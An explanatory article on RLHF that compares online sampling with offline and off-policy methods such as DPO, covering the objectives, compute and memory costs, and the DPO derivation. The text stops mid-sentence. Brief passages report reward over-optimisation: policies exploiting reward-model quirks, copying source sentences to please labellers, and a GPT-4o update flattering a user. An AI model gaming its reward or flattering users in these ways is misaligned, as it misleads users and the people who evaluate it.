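# Offline and Off-Policy Simplifications of RLHF: What Online Sampling Costs and What Is Lost Without It

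## What RLHF optimises, and what online, offline and off-policy mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good output. Researchers first used it on control problems and Atari games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages that follow pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of web text. A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then ran on into fragments about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that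 had gone through RLHF and other training after pre-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

In standard RLHF, the model generates new responses throughout the last stage of training, and a second model scores them. Generating these responses takes a lot of compute. Offline methods avoid it by training on a fixed set of responses, while off-policy methods reuse responses from older versions of the model. What either method loses depends on what the full procedure computes.

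### From a prompt to a score

Most later work on RLHF starts from the InstructGPT recipe, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to prompts such as "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?", and the model learns to predict those answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), using the same loss as in pre-training. According to Lambert, this step uses roughly 10,000 examples.

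The fine-tuned model will now answer the shirt question, though not always well, so the developers have it write two answers. Answer A is to blot the stain, cover it with salt and rinse in cold water. Answer B explains the chemistry of tannins for three paragraphs, then recommends finding a dry cleaner. A labeller picks A. Picking the better answer is easier than grading each one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of the method to language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

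A reward model turns such choices into a number. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

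If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$, averaged over the collected comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a reward of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

The labels behind these scores are noisy, so a reward model fitted to them is at best a summary of conflicting judgements. On four-way comparisons, where random guessing would give 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on a task about positive sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

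### The objective

For the last step the language model becomes what reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. Developers start the policy at the fine-tuned model, keep a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and then adjust $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

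where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. On its own it would favour any text that happens to score well, readable or not. The second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

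The KL penalty is zero when the policy and the reference policy have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference would rarely produce. In practice one can subtract the penalty from each response's score, which gives the reward $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. If training has made answer A twenty times as likely as under the reference policy, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ (the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries) the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.3.

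Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the output. In their style tasks, where labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. The reason most relevant to online and offline training is that they trained their reward model on the starting model's responses, so its scores become less trustworthy for text unlike those responses.

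Both terms are averages over $y \sim \pi$, the responses that the policy itself produces. We cannot compute these averages exactly because there are too many possible responses. The GPT-2 model in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even the 24-token continuations in the style tasks allow about $10^{113}$ possibilities. Training therefore samples some responses and averages over those. Each update changes the policy, and with it the distribution from which the next samples should come. Supervised fine-tuning does not require the model to generate responses during training, because its loss is an average over answers that people wrote beforehand.

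### How sampled responses change the policy

The algorithms that made RLHF popular are policy-gradient methods. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes that response more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $J$ for the objective,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

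Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. The multiplier $A$, called the advantage, is the response's reward (KL penalty included) minus a baseline that estimates the policy's usual reward on that prompt. The logarithm comes from the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of a sum over all possible responses into an average over sampled ones. The samples have to come from $\pi_\theta$, because the plain average over another model's responses is in general not the gradient of the objective.

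Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response makes updates much less noisy without changing the expected update. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the shirt question, with rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. Using their mean, 0.4, as a rough baseline gives advantages of 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.8. The answer with a reward of 0.2 becomes less likely, even though its reward is positive, because it scored below the average of the four.

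Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, takes one or more update steps on each batch of responses, commonly one to four according to Lambert. From the second step on, the responses come from a slightly older policy than the one being trained. PPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Once the ratio is more than a set margin from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. PPO also trains a value model, another large network, which predicts the expected reward from each token onward to supply a baseline for that token.

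Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, saves memory by dropping the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, as in the shirt example, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's ratio and cut-off.

### Responses, scores and labels

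The terms "online" and "offline" are ambiguous because a training run can refresh some of its data and not the rest. The responses may come from the current policy or from an archive. Their scores may come from a reward model during training or from a file. The underlying human labels may be recent judgements of the current policy's output or months-old judgements of another model's output. In ordinary PPO-based RLHF, the reward model scores each new response, but no human reads it.

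The table compares four procedures. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known offline method, which trains the policy on compared pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

| Procedure | New responses | New scores | New human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | never | never; a stored choice between two responses stands in for a score | never |
| PPO-based RLHF with a frozen reward model | every batch | every batch | never |
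| DPO in rounds | once per round | once per round, from a reward model or another judge | only if people judge the new pairs |
| RLHF with continuing human labelling | every batch | every batch, from a reward model that developers periodically retrain | throughout training |

Papers define offline and online differently. Ziegler and colleagues based the distinction on the labels. In their "offline" runs, PPO trained the policy on two million fresh responses that it generated itself, but people had judged only the original model's outputs. In the "online" runs, people continued labelling during training, and the reward model was retrained 19 times. Online labelling made almost no difference on the two style tasks. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels in each condition, evaluators preferred the online policy's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction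 gives 71% for Reddit). The evidence is thin because repeating runs with human labellers is so expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the matching gap on an automatic metric may be largely noise.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same distinction, calling a method offline if it collects no further human feedback during training. It therefore counts RAFT as offline, even though RAFT generates fresh responses, ranks them with a fixed reward model and fine-tunes on the best. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) says that RLHF would be an online problem if people judged every response, but developers convert it into an offline one because keeping people in the loop is too expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls an algorithm online if it can query the source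 of preferences during training, and iterative if it does so in large batches. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes online RLHF as improving the reward model and the policy together as new preference data arrive. *Q-Probe* (2024) doesn't require the feedback to come from people. It calls access online if the learner can get a score for any response to a training prompt, whether from a person or from unit tests on code, and offline if the learner has only stored labels.

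Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually define online and offline by the source of the responses instead. Lambert treats the choice between DPO-like methods and reinforcement learning as one between offline and online data, although the standard PPO recipe has a frozen reward model and would count as offline under Ziegler and colleagues' definition. In this usage, training is online if the responses come from the current policy or nearly so, offline if developers collect them before training and never refresh them, and semi-online if the policy regenerates them only every so many updates. This convention is more useful for judging how much generating responses during training helps. But a claim that online training beats offline training can mean either that fresh responses help or that fresh labels help, depending on which the experiment varied.

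On-policy and off-policy are narrower terms that describe where the responses in a given update come from. A survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*, counts learning as on-policy when the model trains on responses sampled from its current version. Anything else is off-policy, whether the responses come from human writers, a stronger model, stored preference pairs or an earlier version of the same model. The survey notes that this is related to, but different from, the offline/online distinction in reinforcement learning, which concerns whether the dataset is fixed. A system that constantly generates responses but trains on ones from fifty updates ago is off-policy but not offline, and its staleness is fifty updates. A fixed set of pairs that developers sampled from the supervised fine-tuned model is on-policy for the first DPO update, then becomes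 increasingly off-policy as the model changes. Even textbook PPO is slightly off-policy, because it takes several steps on each batch.

### The learned reward is a proxy

The objective maximises the learned reward $r$, but people wanted a good answer about the shirt, and $r$ is only a fitted guess at which answers they prefer. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises this proxy score but lowers true quality, usually after first improving it. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer track quality. His examples include wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than plain ones, and the repetition of rare tokens to which a quirk of the reward model gives high scores.

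Lambert reproduces a measurement from 2022 work on Anthropic's early assistants. The researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. So a method that maximises $r$ more faithfully need not give better answers, and past some point it may well give worse ones. If a comparison of online with offline training reports only the learned reward, we can learn from it which optimiser is stronger, but we need human judges or some other independent check to know whether the answers improved.

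The split-dataset test can catch errors in fitting the labels but not faults in the labels, because both halves share those faults. Lambert mentions an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". He suggests that preference data weighted too heavily towards being supportive can reinforce such behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues found a milder case in summarisation, where their policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its output to human-written reference summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. This happened in the online version of the experiment, which used new responses, scores and human labels throughout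 training.

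## What it costs to sample from the model during training

Generating responses is usually the slowest part of online training, and the time it takes depends mostly on how long the responses are. In recent measurements, generation took from about a quarter to more than nine-tenths of the time in a training step.

### One training step

Suppose that each step uses 128 prompts with eight responses to each, or 1,024 responses in all. With PPO, the step goes like this:

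1. The policy generates the 1,024 responses, which engineers call rollouts. Most systems do this with a dedicated inference program, of the same kind that serves a finished chatbot to its users.
2. The reward model scores every response. For mathematics and code, a short program can check the final answer or run tests instead, which yields what researchers call a verifiable reward.
3. The frozen reference policy assigns a probability to every token of every response, because the KL penalty depends on these. The training program also recomputes the current policy's own probabilities.
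4. The value model makes its predictions, and the training program turns these and the rewards into advantages. GRPO needs only the rewards.
5. The training program computes the gradients and updates the policy, along with the value model if there is one.
6. The system copies the new weights to the inference program, and the next step begins.

Step 3 recomputes probabilities that the inference program has just calculated because the two programs can give the same token different probabilities, even when their weights are identical. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make generation more efficient, explains that this happens because the programs round numbers differently or use different code.

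DPO on a fixed dataset needs only steps 3 and 5. The policy and the reference policy each assign probabilities to the two stored responses in a pair, and DPO uses these probabilities to update the policy. Because the stored responses and the reference policy never change, developers can compute the reference probabilities once, before training, and then remove the reference policy from memory.

### What has to fit in memory

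PPO uses up to four models: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference policy. It trains the first two and keeps the other two frozen. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. A model in training also needs memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for the same model. If all four models have 8 billion parameters, PPO needs about 288 GB before it stores any text.

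Without the value model, as in GRPO, the total is 160 GB. A verifiable reward makes the reward model unnecessary too, which lowers the total to 144 GB. Some recipes also drop the KL penalty, and with it the reference policy. DPO also needs 144 GB, for the policy being trained and a frozen reference. By this count, DPO needs half as much memory for weights as PPO, but as much as GRPO with a verifiable reward. The four models don't have to be the same size. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used reward and value models with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion.

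Online training also needs memory for generation. The inference program holds its own copy of the policy's weights and a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token. By the formula in *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), this cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, so a single response of 8,000 tokens takes about a gigabyte.

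DPO can run into memory limits too. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. The larger one has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. Its DPO run didn't fit on 16 GPUs because the policy, its optimiser state and the reference policy were all in memory together at the peak of each step. It ran on 32, which happened to be free on a shared university cluster. Reinforcement learning on the same model later ran on 16, but only because the team trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

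### Why generating text is slow

A language model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text. Kim and colleagues estimated that Nvidia's A100 reads from memory at an effective speed of roughly 1,600 GB per second. At that speed, reading the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model takes 10 milliseconds, so an 8,000-token response takes at least 80 seconds, however fast the GPU does the arithmetic.

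Generating many responses in parallel is much more efficient, because each time the GPU reads the weights it produces a token for every response. With enough responses in progress, speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by reading the weights, and the GPU stays busy. But responses finish at different times, so towards the end of a batch the GPU still reads all of the weights at every step to produce only a few tokens.

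The later stages of the step don't have this problem, because once a response exists, the GPU can process all of its tokens in parallel. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using 32 GPUs. Generating the responses took 133.6 seconds per step on average, and computing the policy's probabilities for them afterwards took 17.9 seconds.

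### Waiting for the longest response

In the simplest design, the update can't begin until every response in the batch is complete, so one slow response delays the whole step. Kim and colleagues recorded when each response finished in one step of training Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. The step generated 1,024 responses on eight A100 GPUs, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Half of the responses finished within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. So the system spent three-quarters of the generation phase waiting for roughly ten responses. The delay was shorter with Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of responses again finished within 30 seconds and the last took 88.

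Larger runs show the same pattern. In *History Rhymes*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) examine one step in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, which ByteDance trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning on 64 GPUs. The first GPU to finish its share of the responses then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

Training on whichever responses finish first avoids the wait but changes what the model learns from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this while developing *SortedRL*, a scheduler that groups responses by length. When they loaded more prompts than they needed and kept only the first responses to finish, the training data skewed towards short answers, and the model's score on logic puzzles soon stopped improving. Their finished system avoids this by holding back new prompts until it has used every prompt in the current group.

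That version cut the idle share of generation capacity from 74% to under 6%, yet it produced only 7.6% more tokens per second. One likely reason is that it discards half-finished responses whenever the weights change, to stay on-policy. A variant that keeps the unfinished text and continues it with the new weights was 39% faster than the baseline, but part of each continued response comes from an older policy. On the logic puzzles, this variant's responses rapidly grew very long and its performance never recovered.

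### Generation's share of the step

If generation takes 70 seconds of a 100-second step, a method that needs no generation still has 30 seconds of work left, so it can speed up each step by a factor of at most 100/30, or about 3.3. More generally, if generation takes up a share $R$ of the step and becomes $\alpha$ times faster, the whole step speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{R/\alpha + (1-R)}$$

which approaches $1/(1-R)$ as generation becomes free. The table applies this limit to the published measurements.

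| Run | Task and length limit | Generation's share of step time | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 30B model, first stage | school arithmetic, 4,096 tokens | 23% | 1.3× |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B model, first stage | school arithmetic, 4,096 tokens | 37% | 1.6× |
| Gholipour and colleagues | shorter, production-style responses | 49% | 2.0× |
| Gholipour and colleagues | the same workload with long reasoning | 58% | 2.4× |
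| Kim and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics, about 8,000 tokens | 58–71% | 2.4–3.5× |
| Iso and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 65–72% | 2.9–3.6× |
| Cheng and colleagues, 8B model, second stage | six kinds of task, 16,384 tokens | 81% | 5.2× |
| Cheng and colleagues, 30B model, second stage | six kinds of task, 16,384 tokens | 87% | 7.5× |
| He and colleagues, 32B models | code and mathematics, 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) | 6× and 11× |
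| He and colleagues | 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | over 20× |

The runs differ in model, hardware and software, so small differences between rows mean little. But longer responses clearly raise the share of training time spent on generation. The most convincing evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained the same two models first on short responses and then on long ones. In the short stage, updating the larger model took 41% of the total time and generating its responses took 23%. The share spent on generation can also rise within a single run as responses get longer. In one run that He and colleagues describe, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

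None of these runs is RLHF in the original sense, where a learned reward model scores chat answers. Most of them train reasoning models with verifiable rewards, which take very little time to compute. In Cheng and colleagues' run, scoring took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. A reward model, by contrast, has to process every response, and PPO's value model adds another pass and another update. Chat answers are also usually much shorter than reasoning traces. These differences suggest that generation takes a smaller share of training time in classic RLHF, perhaps closer to the top rows of the table than the bottom ones, but this is a guess from similar cases.

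For early RLHF, the total compute is known, but not the share used for sampling. According to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, training the 175-billion-parameter model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and pre-training GPT-3, the starting model, took 3,640. PPO therefore used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and less than 2% as much as pre-training. Operation counts probably understate how much GPU time generation takes, since a GPU does little arithmetic while it waits for data from memory.

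The speed-up limit covers only the time per step, not how many steps a method needs or whether it ever reaches the same quality. Gholipour and colleagues therefore define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a given level of quality, and find that the literature rarely measures it this way. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 have reported gains both in how efficiently the system generates responses and in how much the model learns from them.

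### Faster generation with the same samples

Online training is also getting faster, so a fair comparison for an offline method is an online run with fast generation. Speculative decoding, for example, speeds up generation by using a faster draft model to propose several tokens, which the policy then evaluates in one parallel pass. An acceptance rule ensures that the responses have the same distribution as if the policy had generated them by itself.

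With this technique, Iso and colleagues generated responses 1.5 times as fast for a model that could already reason and 1.8 times as fast for one they trained from its pre-trained base. Accuracy during training was indistinguishable from that of the ordinary runs. The whole training step became only about 1.4 times as fast in both cases, because the other stages took as long as before. In the base-model run, generation now took 56.6 of the step's 107.5 seconds, so removing it entirely would make the step 2.1 times as fast, compared with 3 times for the original version.

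Drafting tokens doesn't always speed up generation. Iso and colleagues also tried a simple method that drafts by matching short word sequences instead of using a model, and it made generation slower, in one case by a factor of two. The system built by He and colleagues drafts from the policy's earlier responses to the same prompt, and they report that this and better scheduling together made training up to 2.6 times as fast. But when Kim and colleagues tested a related method that reuses old responses, generation took 2–5% longer than without it. Their own method, which drafts with a compressed copy of the policy, cut the time per step by 7–16%. Developers can also generate the next batch while the current update is running, but those responses are slightly stale because they come from the policy before the update.

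### GPU-hours for a whole project

Timings of single steps don't show the total resources that training uses. Cheng and colleagues give an unusually complete account for their two Cantonese models. After some further pre-training, they fine-tuned each model on example answers, then trained it with DPO and finally with GRPO in two stages. The first GRPO stage used short arithmetic problems, and the second used harder tasks with much longer responses.

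| Training stage | 8B model (GPU-hours) | 30B model (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47 | 107 |
| DPO | 14 | 115 |
| GRPO, short responses | 11 | 33 |
| GRPO, long responses | 430 | 1,223 |
| Failed GRPO attempts | none reported | about 775 |

The successful reinforcement-learning runs took 1,697 GPU-hours, six times the 283 for supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined. (An appendix gives 327 for these two stages plus the further pre-training. That doesn't match the paper's table, which lists the pre-training separately, at 302 hours on Google's TPU chips.) Generation accounts for roughly 1,400 of the 1,697 if we apply its share of each stage to that stage's GPU-hours. The remaining 280 or so are close to the total for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so nearly all of the extra GPU-hours went to sampling.

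But the DPO hours in the table, calculated as the number of GPUs multiplied by the duration of the training run, leave out the time spent generating responses. To build the preference pairs, the team sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts from each fine-tuned model, or about 243,000 responses per model. A commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored them all, and the team kept 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger one. The larger model's two GRPO stages generated only about 77,000 responses in total. Those responses were longer on average, at around 3,700 tokens in the second stage, but the reasoning text alone in the DPO candidates still totals about 270 million tokens, compared with about 210 million for all of the second-stage responses.

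So an offline method can require as much sampling as an online one, but it doesn't have to sample in hundreds of small batches, each of which has to finish before the next update. A single large job can keep its GPUs full until nearly the end, so some of them sit idle waiting for the last responses once instead of 300 times. The team can also reuse the stored responses if a training run goes wrong. We don't know how many GPU-hours the sampling for DPO took, so the true ratio between the stages must be lower than six to one, by an unknown amount.

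On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about Cantonese and Hong Kong, DPO raised the smaller model's average by 10.2 points with 14 GPU-hours of training, and GRPO added another 3.6 points with 441 GPU-hours. The larger model gained 2.3 points from DPO and 9.0 from GRPO. These gains aren't directly comparable, because GRPO started from the models DPO had already trained. Fine-tuning had also caused the smaller model to often skip its reasoning, a problem the preference pairs were well suited to fix. The main purpose of GRPO was to make the models reason in Cantonese, which multiple-choice questions can't measure.

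### Failed runs, wasted samples and tools

The larger model's second GRPO stage succeeded on the fourth attempt. In the first, the team hadn't corrected for the mismatch between the inference and training programs. The variety of the model's output collapsed and the gradients became huge, yet the validation reward climbed higher than in any later attempt. The second attempt included the correction, but the output still lost much of its variety. The third reserved too much GPU memory for generation and crashed after two steps. For the fourth, the team halved the learning rate and loosened PPO's clipping limit for tokens that training was making more likely. The three failures used about 775 GPU-hours, which raised the total for reinforcement learning by 46%, to 2,472 GPU-hours.

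The compute needed for a single run also limits how much tuning a team can do. Cheng and colleagues compared several learning rates for the further pre-training, where they had plenty of computing time, but didn't compare any for the later stages. Once the preference pairs existed, ten DPO runs on the smaller model would have taken about 140 GPU-hours, a third of what that model's one successful series of GRPO runs took.

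If all the responses in a GRPO group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the compute used to generate them is wasted. Cheng and colleagues looked for prompts that would cause this by having the larger model attempt each of 13,225 problems before training, usually eight times. They then excluded the 28% it never solved and the 18% it always solved. This screening took around 97,000 responses, more than the 58,000 in the training stage that followed, and the 1,697 GPU-hours don't include it.

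The compute and time needed for sampling are harder to predict when the model uses tools. A sample is then a sequence of actions, such as searches, commands or calls to other programs, and each returns a result that the model must process before continuing. According to Gholipour and colleagues, the system also has to process the growing text again after each turn, and the model spends time waiting for its tools. Both vary a lot between samples, which lengthens the wait for the slowest one. Scoring can also become slow if it requires running many software tests or asking another model to judge the result.

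Sampling can also do damage when the model uses tools. A bad chat answer does no harm during training because only the reward model processes it, but a bad command may delete a file or send a request to somebody else's server before a low score can make such commands less likely. Developers therefore have to build isolated environments and keep them isolated throughout training. Training on a fixed set of recorded actions avoids this risk because it doesn't run the actions again.

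## How the reward objective becomes a loss on fixed preference data

DPO needs no sampling during training because the RLHF objective has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses that solution to turn the objective into a loss on stored pairs of responses. The derivation relies on several assumptions, and most later criticism of DPO is about one of them.

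### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose that we know the reward $r(x,y)$ and can choose any distribution over responses. For a single prompt, we can rewrite the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] \;=\; \beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

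The term with $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probability for each response is the reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the two answers about the wine stain are the only possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, answer A has a reward of 1, answer B has a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The multipliers are $e^2\approx 7.39$ for A and 1 for B, which gives 3.69 and 0.5 before rescaling. Dividing by their sum, 4.19, gives probabilities of 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B.

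This step assumes that the policy can be any distribution, including $\pi^*$. It also assumes that the reference policy gives some probability to every response worth having, because a response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward. The formula is of little direct use for a real model because computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response.

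### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

$$r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_B\mid x)}$$

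In the example, $0.5\log(0.881/0.5)$ is 0.283 and $0.5\log(0.119/0.5)$ is −0.717. Each is below its true reward by $\beta\log Z = 0.717$, and their difference is exactly 1.

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry formula equals one of this form plus a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the predicted choices or the optimal policy, so searching over policies instead of rewards loses nothing. But the proof again requires a policy that can represent any distribution over responses.

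### Putting the policy into the preference model

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that they choose A is $\sigma$ of the reward difference, or $\sigma(1)=0.731$ here. We can now write that probability without mentioning a reward. The optimal policy is unknown, but the choices are in the dataset, so we replace $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and look for the one that makes the recorded choices most likely. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, this gives the DPO loss:

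$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of $r$. The average is now over the set of stored comparisons $\mathcal{D}$ instead of the policy's own responses.

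This loss is minimized at $\pi^*$ only if the dataset contains enough comparisons to determine the true choice probabilities and covers the responses that matter. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, but no pair contains C. The loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so for a given ratio it is the same whether C has a probability of 0.01 or 0.9.

Gradient descent on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$, which is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every pair has a weight of one half. When the implicit rewards of A and B differ by 1, a label for A has a weight of 0.269 and a label for B 0.731. Labellers choose A 73.1% of the time, so the opposing gradients cancel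 on average and training settles with A's probability at 0.881. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

### When every label favours the same response

The balance depends on some labels favouring B. If all of them favour A, the loss keeps falling for as long as the ratio grows. It is 0.313 when A has a probability of 0.881 and 0.007 when A has a probability of 0.99995. A larger $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because the minimum is still at a probability of zero for B.

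*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains this through the Bradley-Terry formula. Under the formula, a response that always wins must have an infinite reward advantage, which no finite KL penalty can offset. Labels are often unanimous even when the underlying preference is mild. A single label is always unanimous, and if people prefer A 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour A about half the time.

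A real model shares its weights across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can still restrain it, and developers can stop training early. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using pairs in which the text a classifier scored higher always won. Despite these completely one-sided labels, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence they compared. One-sided labels therefore don't have to ruin a training run, but the loss itself doesn't prevent the damage. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF is partly protected because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and never learns an infinite reward gap.

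Their own method is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that the policy's response beats a response from the model that generated the data, minus a KL penalty with strength $\tau$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. In the form printed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the loss is

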